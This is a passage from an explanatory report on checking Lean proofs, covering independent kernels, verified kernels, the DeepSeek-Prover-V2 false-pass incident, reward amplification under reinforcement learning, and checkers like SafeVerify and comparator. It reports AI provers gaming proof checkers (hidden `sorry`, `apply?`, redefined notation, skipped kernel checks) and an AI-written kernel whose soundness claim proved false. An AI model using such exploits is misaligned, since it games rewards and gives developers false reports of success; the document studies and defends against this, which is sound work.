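Carneiro is writing a formal proof that lean4lean follows Lean's rules, and he keeps its code close to the official kernel's so that the proof reveals more about that kernel too. At the time of the Collatz case, the consistency part of the proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura expects that Carneiro would have found the bug when he reached inductive types, because he could not have completed the proof.

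The Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels on a common set of proofs. Anyone can submit a kernel, and by late November 2026 the list had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. They were written in languages including Rust, Haskell, Java, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting system TeX. The tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, plus 30 corner cases in which either answer is acceptable. The arena ranks kernels first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed.

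Fifteen entries, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Twelve more accepted none but skipped or failed to finish some tests. The other nine accepted at least one invalid proof. These scores help find bad kernels, but a perfect score is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. The tests are public, so a kernel's author can keep fixing the program until it passes them all. Lean's developers add tests after they find a bug, as they did for #14576, but the tests don't cover bugs that nobody has thought of.

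An author's assurance that a checker is sound is weak evidence, as the Lean Kernel Arena entry vow-lean-kernel shows. An AI agent wrote all of it, using Anthropic's Claude Code and a new programming language called Vow. The Arena's page *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the results on the same page show that it accepted two invalid proofs.

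### A kernel with a consistency proof

Claude also wrote most of another kernel, con-leche, but this one comes with a proof of consistency, which Claude wrote too. Breitner closely supervised the work. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche on 15 October as the first kernel written in Lean to be proved consistent.

The proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each term, so that all of Lean's rules hold. The set assigned to `False` is empty, so it has no member that the model could assign to a proof of `False`. Con-leche therefore cannot accept such a proof, as long as the program behaves as its source code specifies.

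This goes further than Carneiro's thesis, which was about rules on paper, because it covers the program's own algorithm. Con-leche accepts all of Mathlib, so Mathlib has a model and contains no proof of `False`.

Both conclusions depend on some assumptions:

- **Set theory.** The set theory that supplies the model has to be consistent. Carneiro's thesis needed the same kind of assumption.
- **The kernel that checked the proof.** The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. In principle, a soundness bug there could have let a faulty proof through. Other kernels can repeat the check, and the Kernel Arena's largest valid tests include one named con-leche, which nanoda accepts.
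- **The compiler and runtime.** The proof is about con-leche's source code. It does not cover the compiler or the runtime, including the number library.

The proof also does not show that con-leche accepts every correct proof. In the Kernel Arena, it accepted no invalid proofs but declined to judge nine tests, six of them valid. One of those was cedar, a large real-world development that the official kernel and nanoda both handled.

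Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a runtime bug from September 2026 in the low-level function that extracts substrings, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The security company exploited it to make Lean's editor show blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel. A proof about a kernel's algorithm could not have ruled out the bug, because the faulty function lies outside that algorithm.

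To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing another separate kernel called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. The two kernels use different compilers and runtimes, so de Moura considers it very unlikely that the same compiler or runtime bug would affect both. But they share the algorithm, the consistency proof and its assumption about set theory, so running both would not protect against an error in any of these. The proof about con-ron also depends on Aeneas describing Rust's behaviour correctly.

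Despite the proof, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, and with eight threads it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds.

Lean 4.35.0 includes the kernels con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a new command, `lake check`. The command exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. The `--paranoid` option also runs the four other kernels and a variant of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where a normal program might continue and give a wrong answer.

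Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels and is also renovating the official one. Breitner makes the same renovations in con-leche and repairs its proof each time, so a change that makes the rules unsound should show up as a proof that no longer works.

### Paulson's objection

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson criticized this approach, writing that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda did not help in the Collatz case either. He compared storing proofs for independent checking to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start.

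Paulson added that the burden of storing proofs had caused the failure. In his view, only systems that store proofs seem to need so much machinery in the kernel, and more machinery means more bugs. Paulson helped create Isabelle, which keeps such machinery outside its kernel, and he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, which is a verified version of HOL Light.

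De Moura's postmortem of 1 August addresses Paulson's argument without mentioning him. He maintains that checking with an independent kernel still works. The attack needed two different bugs in two programs, and a current copy of nanoda would have stopped it. Nanoda also caught every mistake from Selsam's search, which supports his view. He also counts the isolation that proof terms allow as one of their main advantages.

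Both are partly right. Paulson's claim was about detection, and the evidence since July does little to refute it. Gopinathan found the Collatz bug by studying a suspicious proof, and Selsam's AI system found the later ones by searching for them. Nanoda rejected the resulting proofs, but there is no sign that anyone found the bugs because its results differed from the official kernel's.

For a training reward, though, it matters more whether a second kernel blocks a false proof than whether it discovers a new bug. Someone who ran comparator with only the official kernel was exposed to the bug with universe levels. Adding nanoda removed that exposure, so the second kernel did work as a backup, at least when it had been maintained.

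Paulson's argument about large kernels has more support. Two of the five confirmed soundness bugs from July and August were in the code for nested inductive types, which Lean 3 had kept outside its kernel. Adjedj's work on simpler kernels suggests that Lean's developers also see complexity as a problem. But moving to a HOL system would mean giving up Mathlib and the lemmas that provers use from it. Con-leche is a way to keep the complicated rules and prove that the program applying them is consistent. Candle shows that a kernel can be both small and verified.

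### The chance that two kernels fail together

The value of a second kernel depends on how often it fails when the first one does:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose each kernel would accept one in 1,000 of the false proofs that people or models submit. This number is invented to make the comparison easy to follow, and the real rate for ordinary proofs must be far lower.

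| Relationship between the kernels | Chance that the second fails when the first has failed | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Same mistake in a tenth of the cases | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All mistakes the same | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |

Even the first row is not entirely safe for reinforcement learning, which produces very large numbers of proofs. Given a million false submissions, two independent kernels would have about a 63% chance of letting at least one through. In the second row, about 100 would be expected to pass. Each would earn a reward and make similar attempts more likely, so the rate would not stay constant.

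Lean4lean belongs in the last row, at least for the phantom-parameter bug. As the only second check on the Collatz disproof, it would have missed the error. Nanoda has a much better record, since it shared neither that bug nor any of the six mistakes from Selsam's search. But seven cases is a small sample. If nanoda shared a third of the official kernel's mistakes, it would have about a 6% chance of avoiding all seven.

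The Kernel Arena's results are also evidence against full independence. Six of the 36 entries accept the same invalid proof, which tests how kernels treat proofs inside nested types. Some of the six are obviously related, such as nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, so a fairer count includes only one from each family. That leaves nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and metalean-fast, which accept 2, 2, 3 and 5 of the 97 invalid proofs, respectively. If their mistakes fell at random, the chance that all four would accept the same invalid proof at least once would be at most 97 × (2/97) × (2/97) × (3/97) × (5/97), or about 1 in 15,000. They may have copied code from each other, or some rules may be easy to get wrong. In either case, multiplying the separate error rates greatly underestimates the chance of a shared mistake.

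The Collatz disproof reveals a different problem with the calculation. The proof passed both kernels even though their bugs were unrelated, which made the kernels independent in the usual sense. The table covers false proofs that arrive at random, but an attacker, or a model that training rewards for passing the check, can search for one proof that exploits a bug in each kernel. That search can succeed only when both kernels contain an exploitable bug at the same time. If each kernel independently has an even chance of containing one, both are vulnerable a quarter of the time.

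More kernels lower that figure only if they are independent. If the official kernel and the four others in `lake check --paranoid` were independent and each vulnerable half the time, all five would be vulnerable at once only about 3% of the time. But lean4lean follows the official kernel and con-ron follows con-leche, so for mistakes in the algorithm it is safer to count three families, which gives 12.5%. The true figure should be well below that, because con-leche's proof rules out programming mistakes in its own algorithm.

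These odds also change with time. The nanoda bug was already public and fixed when Kumar published the disproof, and an updated copy of nanoda would have rejected it. If a training run keeps the same kernel versions for weeks, its model can likewise go on exploiting bugs that newer versions have fixed.

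## False passes outside the kernel, in training and evaluation

A prover can earn a reward for an invalid proof even if the kernel has no bugs. The kernel checks only the declarations that reach it, not whether they state the theorem the developers wanted, and it doesn't control the script that accepts submissions. A false pass occurs when that script accepts a submission that doesn't prove the intended theorem.

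### How a submission can pass without a proof

The simplest way to get a false pass is a hidden `sorry`. A script that searches the submitted text for the word can miss it, because some tactics insert the placeholder themselves and it also has synonyms. According to *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), AI developers are sometimes surprised to discover these synonyms, presumably because a training run has collapsed.

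An extra axiom can also cause a false pass. The submission can declare one openly, or a tactic such as `native_decide` can add the result of a compiled calculation as an axiom. Trail of Bits found a runtime bug in Lean's substring function that could make such a result false. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position in a text, Lean's definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The kernel could therefore prove that the slice was empty while `native_decide` proved that it was not. `#print axioms` listed the extra axiom, so a script that allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed the bug's memory error about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code five days after it.

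A submission can also change what the statement means, because Lean lets users redefine notation and the operations behind it. In Rute's example, the submission makes the plus sign stand for multiplication. The theorem 1 + 0 = 0 then means 1 × 0 = 0, and the kernel correctly accepts it. Lean still displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0, and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual.

Metaprograms can add a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel. Lean also has a debugging option that turns off the kernel's check. Rute expects training would quickly collapse if a model discovered this option, since it would work on every problem.

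Even without any of these, the script can misread Lean's output. Lean has no single message for a failed proof, so developers have to decide which combination of errors, warnings and exit codes counts as success, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got this wrong in 2025.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing theorem

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model could write out its reasoning before the Lean proof or go straight to the proof. On PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American university competition, the large model solved 49 of 658, far more than earlier provers.

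*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) also reported that the small model, without written reasoning, unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the large one had missed, which raised the combined total to 62. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number. The paper described this as a technique for handling finite sizes, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

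In hindsight, the paper's PutnamBench figures look suspicious. With 1,024 attempts per problem and no written reasoning, the small model solved 23 problems and the large one 16. With written reasoning, the small model solved 11. These results reverse the pattern on every other benchmark in the paper, where the large model did better than the small one and the small one did better with written reasoning.

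The explanation came from users on the Lean community's forum, in a thread called *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025). On 1 May, Wang Jingting, who had been running the small model, noticed that both sample PutnamBench proofs in the paper's appendix used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Other users ran the proofs through their own tools. A checker from the team behind Kimina-Prover, a rival system, reported that the first proof relied on `sorry`. DeepSeek had also released 439 proofs for the miniF2F benchmark, and a text search found `apply?` in one of them.

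`apply?` is a search tool for people. It looks through the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and prints a list of suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry` so that the user can keep working. Lean should then warn that the theorem uses `sorry`, but in the version that DeepSeek used, two problems combined to hide this:

1. `apply?` inserted a special kind of `sorry` that Lean normally uses after it has already reported an error. To spare users a flood of repeated messages, Lean suppresses further errors and warnings about a theorem that contains one. In this case there had been no earlier error, so the user saw nothing.
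2. `Cardinal.toNat` then caused a real error. Every cardinal belongs to some universe, and nothing in the theorem determined which one. Lean could not complete the theorem, and it suppressed this message as well.

As a result, Lean never sent the theorem to the kernel or added it to the environment. The run still ended normally, without an error or a warning about `sorry`. The false miniF2F proof worked the same way, except that its undetermined universe came from a different expression.

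The bug affected Lean up to version 4.12.0, and DeepSeek used 4.9.0, which was then about ten months old. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover and on early preparations for this one, wrote in the thread that the previous prover's checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that he expected the new one did too. He had never seen `apply?` in the previous prover's output.

Rute at first called this a soundness bug in Lean, then withdrew the term after the mathematician Patrick Massot objected that the kernel had never accepted the proofs. The bug was in Lean's reporting, and DeepSeek's script relied on that reporting alone to check whether a theorem existed.

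### What changed in the results

The PutnamBench score later fell from 49 to 47 because two of the formal statements contained mistakes that made them much easier than the original problems, not because of `apply?`. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, found the mistakes while reading the proofs. He also ran all 49 proofs through SafeVerify, a stricter checker written by a forum user, and reported on 3 June that every one passed. After DeepSeek's team tried the corrected statements, the count was 47 of 657. *Hilbert* (2025), a paper about a later prover, lists the same figure.

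The bug did undermine the small model's extra 13 problems, and therefore the combined total of 62. DeepSeek revised its paper that summer. According to posts in the thread Jiang started, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The large model's score in one category of miniF2F's validation set also dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17, and the false proof disappeared from the released files. DeepSeek's headline result on miniF2F, 88.9% of the test set, did not change. When SafeVerify's developer checked the released miniF2F proofs, only the one with `apply?` failed.

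The error barely affected the large model's scores, but it affected the small model's so much that the paper presented a fault in the checker as a mathematical skill.

### Did training reward the pattern?

The first version of the paper suggests that the bug affected DeepSeek's training as well as its evaluation. Its results for the miniF2F validation set came mostly from proofs the team collected during training. The large model then made a further attempt at the problems that were still unsolved, and the paper marks the two it solved this way. Neither is in the category that contained the false proof, so the check used in training must have accepted that proof. Since Ren and colleagues added accepted proofs to the data for the next model, the false proof very likely became a training example.

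The forum's users suspected that the large model had written the proof, because the paper's table attributes the results to that model. But a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the details of proofs during this stage, so it could have written the proof instead.

It is harder to say how often training rewarded the pattern. Ren and colleagues say the small model used `Cardinal.toNat` frequently, and they gave that model its own round of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for any proof that Lean verified. If that round used the same script, it would have rewarded every false proof of this kind. But Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, pointed out that the model had not learned to use this "guaranteed winning move" everywhere. A model that had fully learned the trick should have solved far more than 23 problems. Training probably rewarded the trick more than once but ended before the model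 learned to use it everywhere.

### Why training magnifies a rare false pass

SafeVerify's developer, commenting on Rute (2025) in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, expected any model trained with reinforcement learning to keep using an exploit once it had found one.

Suppose that training proceeds in rounds. In each round the model makes many attempts, the developers keep those that pass, and the next model learns to produce attempts in the same proportions as the ones they kept. Honest attempts pass 10% of the time. An exploit always passes, but at first only 1 attempt in 10,000 uses it. The odds of an attempt being an exploit then change as follows:

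new odds = old odds × (exploit's pass rate / honest pass rate)

The pass rates are 1 and 0.1, so the odds grow tenfold each round. They start at 1 to 9,999 and reach 10,000 to 9,999 after four rounds.

| Round | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass | Passing attempts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
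| 4 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 90.9% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see almost no change for three rounds, then a jump in the fourth that could easily look like a breakthrough.

The example assumes that the honest pass rate stays at 10%. If training raised it to 50%, the odds would only double each round. On hard problems, where perhaps 1% of honest attempts pass, they would grow a hundredfold each round. The example also assumes that the exploit works on every problem, that each model copies the accepted attempts exactly, and that nobody inspects them. In practice, developers usually limit how much a model can change in one step, and the DeepSeek exploit needed an expression with an undetermined universe, which doesn't fit naturally into every proof.

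The group method described earlier compares each attempt with others at the same theorem, so it can also reinforce a rare false pass much more strongly than an ordinary correct proof. DeepSeek's training used groups of 32. If half the attempts in a group pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1. If only one passes, as when an exploit succeeds once on a theorem the model can't otherwise prove, its advantage is about 5.6. Each training step covered 256 theorems, or 8,192 attempts, so an exploit that appeared once in 10,000 attempts would have had about a 56% chance of appearing in any given step.

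### Two audits from 2026

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu set out to audit every proof that the developers of three recent provers had released. Their software lists the axioms behind each proof, searches for banned tactics, looks for counterexamples to the statement, and scores how well the formal statement matches the informal one.

An axiom audit of 635 miniF2F proofs found no `sorry`. When only Lean's standard axioms were allowed, all 438 DeepSeek proofs passed, as did 186 of 197 from Kimina-Prover. The other 11 used `native_decide`, so they depend on the compiler but aren't necessarily wrong. Goedel-Prover-V2 could not be audited because the files released as its proofs contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

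This is a good result for DeepSeek and Kimina, but it covers only proofs that the developers chose to publish. The DeepSeek set had also already been cleaned up. Forum users counted 439 proofs in the original release, and the 438 in the audit match what remained after DeepSeek removed the false one. (The matching score raised a separate concern, flagging 15.2% of DeepSeek's test-set statements as poor matches for the original problems.)

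In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) generated new proofs instead, comparing two ways of using a prover without retraining it. In the first, the model makes a fixed number of independent attempts at each theorem. In the second, a search program breaks the theorem into possible intermediate steps, has the model write complete proofs along each route, and gives more attempts to the routes that score well. The score combines the share of attempts that Lean accepts with the model's rating of the proposed step.

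Vamshi and Yang tested three provers on four benchmarks. Their acceptance check compiled each proof and scanned it for `sorry`. They then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had passed, whether or not it looked suspicious. They found false passes only from DeepSeek's small model, and only on PutnamBench:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" before the audit | Problems solved after it |
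|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Increasing the number of independent attempts per problem from 32 to 128 added five apparent solutions, four of which were false passes.

At 128 attempts, search produced 19 false passes and independent attempts produced 8, but Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search method. The proportions support them, since 43% of the solutions found by search were false, compared with 44% of those from independent attempts. Search seems to have found more solutions of every kind the model could produce, including those that used its exploit. However, these are small numbers from single runs, and at 32 attempts the shares were 41% for search and 31% for independent attempts.

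All of this happened on Lean 4.15.0, which no longer had the bug that made theorems vanish. The model still wrote proofs with `apply?`, and Lean now recorded the resulting theorems as depending on `sorryAx`. A scan of the submitted text could not catch this, because the word `sorry` did not appear there. So correcting the checker does not remove a habit that an earlier checker rewarded. A new model that is built from an existing one, or trained on its proofs, can inherit the habit too.

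The audit used `#print axioms`, which reveals missing proofs and extra axioms but not a changed theorem statement. Vamshi and Yang say that they are not experts in Lean and relied on it to report dependencies correctly.

### Stronger checks

#### Listing the axioms

A script can require that `#print axioms` returns a list for the right theorem and that the list contains only the three standard axioms. This would have caught the DeepSeek proofs, because the command would have reported an unknown name instead of returning a list. As Rute explains, `sorryAx` would not have appeared, because the theorem did not exist. A script that only searched the output for `sorryAx` would still have accepted the proofs.

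The output of `#print axioms` can also be wrong. While investigating the DeepSeek case, the forum user Thomas Zhu found that Lean 4.19.0 could report no axioms for a theorem that used `sorry`. Lean did print an error, so a script that checked for errors as well as axioms would have rejected the theorem. But `#print axioms` runs in the same process as the submission, and a metaprogram can change what it prints.

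#### Replaying the proof in a fresh process

The tool lean4checker reads Lean's compiled files and sends their declarations through the kernel again. It catches theorems that a metaprogram added without a kernel check, and some errors in how Lean tracks the environment.

Replay alone would have missed the DeepSeek proofs because Lean never stored the theorem, leaving nothing to replay. An empty file would pass for the same reason. Replay also does not detect a changed meaning, since a theorem about multiplication remains valid however Lean displays it.

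#### SafeVerify

SafeVerify adds the missing comparison between the intended theorem and the submitted one. It takes one file with the intended theorem and `sorry` in place of the proof, and a second file with the submission. It replays both, then checks that every theorem in the first file appears in the second with the same type and no extra axioms.

The checker's developer adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it overnight on DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs. It rejected the false one because the theorem was "not found in submission". It also caught a forum user's proof that the square root of 2 is 2. That proof had redefined the square-root notation to return the number unchanged, so its type did not match the target.

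Carneiro looked at SafeVerify's code and found that it trusted whatever a submission imported, so a submission spread over several files could hide something in an import. The developer had designed SafeVerify for single files that import only trusted libraries, for which this gap doesn't matter. SafeVerify also loads compiled files produced by the submission, which is how the malformed number of January 2026 got past it.

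#### Comparator

In May 2025, Rute proposed that Lean's developers should officially support a tool that checks the proof term, tracks its axioms and compares the result with a trusted statement. Comparator now does all three. The page Lean's *Comparator* explains how:

1. Comparator builds the trusted file, called the challenge, and the submitted file, called the solution. It does this in a sandbox that restricts what their code can change on the computer.
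2. It exports the declarations from both files as text, without loading the compiled files into its own process.
3. It checks that the theorem's statement is the same in both, including every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It sends the solution's declarations through the kernel, and through other kernels if the user has asked for them.

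Step 3 catches a submission that redefines addition, and it would also catch one that changes the definition of a symbol three levels down in the statement. The sandbox and the export file prevent any code that runs while Lean builds the submission from reaching the checker.

If someone compiles the submission outside the sandbox before running comparator, its code may change the challenge file, and comparator would then check the proof against the wrong theorem. The Lean Language Reference also warns that the challenge itself could still contain a mistake or be presented misleadingly.

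Comparator cannot fully judge problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and requires a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to the answer. A solution could give "the Riemann hypothesis" as its answer, prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, and pass every formal check. Lean's developers therefore say that a person or another program must always inspect such answers.

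The table shows what each check would catch if a developer used it alone.

| Check | Theorem missing | Hidden `sorry` or extra axiom | Statement changed | Kernel skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing axioms | Yes, if the script requires a list | Yes | No | No |
| Replay with lean4checker | No | No | No | Yes |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SafeVerify and comparator have the same entries, but comparator gives better protection when the submission's code attacks the checker.

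#### The cost of checking during training

Bailey argued in 2025 that replaying a whole environment was too slow for a training loop and that AI developers would choose speed over a standard tool whenever the two conflicted. As a compromise, Rute suggested running fast checks all the time, checking against a stored copy of the library when resources allow, and saving the full replay for nightly runs and final results. SafeVerify's developer wanted the safest possible check inside the loop, because finding an exploit after a long training run takes more resources than preventing it.

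The tenfold example gives some support to Rute's compromise. If a developer ran the strict check on 300 randomly chosen passing proofs in each round, the chance of finding the exploit would be about 26% in the first round and 95% in the second, when only one attempt in a thousand would use it. The developer could then remove the false proofs and go back to an earlier version of the model. This works only if the strict check detects the exploit and the developer audits throughout training, because checking only the final benchmark results would not stop the model from using the exploit.

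### A wager on the next false proof

In September 2026, Max and Thomas, who both work with formal methods, publicly bet $256 on whether these defences will hold. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on the community's forum, and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. Otherwise Thomas wins. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

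Max expects AI companies to train heavily on theorem proving because Lean offers such a clear reward. He notes that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and he thinks they will become good enough to get past a quick expert review. His background in computer security makes him doubt any claim that a system has no holes left. He cites Rowhammer, an attack that exploits the physics of memory chips, as an example of how software can fail in ways its designers never considered. He admits that the false Collatz disproof didn't come close to winning the bet, since anyone who reviewed it could see the cheat.

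Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, and worries about a small exploit buried in millions of lines of AI-written code. But he is betting on the investigators, who can use Lean's own metaprogramming to examine a suspicious proof in many ways. He thinks an exploit that passes one check will usually look unusual under another. For example, the elaborator rejects the type that the kernel wrongly accepted in the Collatz case. Code that interferes with Lean also tends to use a few distinctive functions, which people can search for. Because comparator exports the proof as plain data, investigators can study it without running the submission's code.

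Thomas's case seems stronger for exploits that leave traces in the code or the exported proof. A subtly wrong definition may leave none, because every part of Lean can work correctly on it. He concedes that his analysis barely addresses such mistakes on the trusted side, and one of them would win Max the bet.

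## How people build and review Mathlib

The kernel cannot check whether a definition means what its author intended, so people make that judgement for Mathlib. Several hundred contributors write the library, and a much smaller group reviews their changes before they go in. AI provers inherit the decisions of both groups.

### From 15,000 lines to 2.5 million

Mathlib began in the summer of 2017, when Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and Johannes Hölzl took parts of Lean's core library and started a separate project. In its first two years it grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines, not counting blank lines and comments, according to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019). By then 73 people had contributed and 11 maintainers managed their work.

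The community then had to port the whole library to Lean 4, which cannot run code written for Lean 3. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Carneiro wrote a program that translated what it could, and from late 2022 contributors repaired the output file by file. They ported about a million lines in ten months, roughly a dozen files a day. Where a faithful translation failed, they left a note describing the problem and the workaround. Mathlib had well over 5,000 of these notes when the port ended in 2023, and about 1,500 remained two years later.

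The table shows how the library has grown. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from the Lean community's end-of-year review, *2021*. Michael Rothgang, a maintainer at the University of Bonn, gave the later figures in two talks, *Growing mathlib* and *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026).

| Date | Theorems | Definitions | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 44,038 | 15,437 | 132 |
| End of 2021 | 72,847 | 24,861 | 209 |
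| Autumn 2025 | 230,000 | 116,000 | 650 |
| August 2026 | 285,000 | 135,000 | 770 |

By October 2026, Hales put the library at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines. These counts make it look slightly larger than it is. Lean generates many of the definitions automatically, and reviewers ask contributors to break long proofs into small lemmas, which raises the number of theorems. Van Doorn (2025) announced in *2 million* that Mathlib had passed two million lines, and the number theorist Kevin Buzzard replied that he had heard over 300,000 of them were blank.

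### What a definition costs

A bad definition does more harm than a clumsy proof. Every later statement about the concept depends on the definition, and changing it can break thousands of proofs. A clumsy proof does little harm because someone can replace it later without affecting the theorems that use it.

An author first has to choose how general to make a definition. A calculus textbook can define the derivative only for real numbers. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib's values*, Mathlib's calculus also has to work over the p-adic numbers, which number theorists use, and its manifolds can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space. It uses modules, which are like vector spaces except that the scalars only have to form a ring, such as the integers, where division isn't always possible. Theorems about modules therefore apply to vector spaces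 too.

Mathlib's definitions sometimes look odd because they are chosen for convenience. For example, Mathlib sets the integral of a non-integrable function to 0, where a textbook would leave it undefined. The integral of 2f is then twice the integral of f for every real function f, because if f is not integrable, neither is 2f, and both integrals are 0. Anyone who uses this rule can therefore skip the proof that f is integrable.

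The definition also has to fit the library's hierarchy of algebraic structures. Lean finds these structures through type classes, which are records that it looks up automatically. If a user writes a * b for two elements of a group, for example, Lean searches for the multiplication. Mathlib used to have a single class for ordered commutative monoids, which are sets with a commutative multiplication, an identity element and an order that the multiplication respects. A theorem about them now lists the parts separately:

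```lean
-- before
[OrderedCommMonoid M]
-- after
[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

The old version is shorter, but it needed a new class for each combination of an order and an algebraic structure. Three kinds of order and five kinds of structure could require 15 combined classes. Lean searched through these classes even when it only needed a multiplication, and a search fails only after trying every possibility. The problem grew after the move to Lean 4. Baanen and colleagues report that the contributor Yuyang Zhao separated the orders from the algebraic structures, which cut the time for these searches by 20% and sped up compilation of the whole library by 6%.

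Reviewers also watch for "diamonds", where Lean can reach the same structure by two routes. For example, the product of two metric spaces gets one topology from the topologies of the two spaces and another from the distance function on pairs. The two are equal, but if the kernel can't confirm this by computation, a lemma about one may fail to apply to the other, with a confusing error message.

Finally, the author has to supply basic lemmas, which programmers call the definition's API. For the `IsEven` definition from the even-numbers proof, they might state that 0 and 2 are even, that 1 is not, that any multiple of an even number is even, and that n is even exactly when it leaves remainder 0 on division by 2. A proof that uses only these lemmas works whether the definition is written with a = 2 * b or a = r + r, while a proof that uses the definition directly may need repair when the definition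 changes.

Proving these lemmas also tests the definition. With the mistaken definition `a = 3 * b`, nobody could have proved that 2 is even. In a forum discussion of what a bug in Mathlib looks like, one participant described a definition that is right for commutative rings but subtly wrong for noncommutative ones. The participant wrote that such a mistake usually becomes obvious when someone tries to prove the general case.

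### Two definitions on their way in

Contributors propose a change through a pull request, which shows the new code and collects comments on it. One such request from 2026 adds a definition called `IsStrongPrelimit`. It concerns cardinals, the sizes of finite and infinite sets. Mathlib already had strong limit cardinals, which are the nonzero cardinals c such that 2^x is less than c whenever x is. The new definition drops the word "nonzero":

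```lean
def IsStrongPrelimit (c : Cardinal) : Prop := ∀ x < c, 2 ^ x < c
```

(This is the idea, not necessarily the exact code.) The two definitions differ only at zero. The distinction can still save work, because a theorem that also holds for zero no longer needs a proof that c is not zero. The pull request uses the definition immediately, but its description mistakenly states the condition as x being less than 2^c whenever x is less than c, which is true of every cardinal c. Lean would have accepted a definition with the same mistake.

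On 13 May 2026, the Lean community's *Maintainers page* listed this request among those that had been marked ready to merge but had stalled.

Tanner Duve's proposal to add free monads had a longer review. A monad is a programming pattern for chaining together steps with side effects, such as reading input or changing stored data. A free monad records the steps without fixing how to carry them out, so the programmer can choose later. The pull request added 696 lines that define free monads, prove that they obey the usual monad laws, and use them to implement some standard effects.

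Baanen and colleagues reproduce the review dashboard from the summer of 2025, when the proposal had spent 66 days in review and gathered 146 comments, about one for every five lines. It had two approvals and a label showing that an experienced reviewer considered it ready, but its status had not changed for a month and nobody was assigned to it. The kernel checks a typical proof in seconds at most, so almost all of this time was spent on design questions or on waiting for someone to answer them.

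### Who may approve a change

Anyone can review a pull request. A group of experienced reviewers can recommend a change to the maintainers, but only a maintainer can give final approval. A bot then rebuilds the library with the change and merges it if everything still compiles. In January 2025, Rothgang counted 4,986 recently merged changes, of which 1,659 had a reviewer's recommendation first (*Scaling mathlib*, 2025).

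Programs handle some of the routine work. When Baanen and colleagues wrote, Mathlib used more than 50 linters, which are programs that flag problems such as missing documentation, unused hypotheses and fragile combinations of tactics. Reviewers concentrate on what these programs miss. The community's slogan is "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point", and its guidance tells reviewers to ask:

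- Do the definitions say what a mathematician would expect? This is the most important question, and complicated definitions get the most attention.
- Do the theorems assume as little as possible and conclude as much as possible?
- Are there enough basic lemmas, and can Lean's automatic tactics find them?
- Will the code survive changes elsewhere? The maintainers agree to look after accepted code indefinitely.
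- Are names and locations easy to guess, so that people can find the result?

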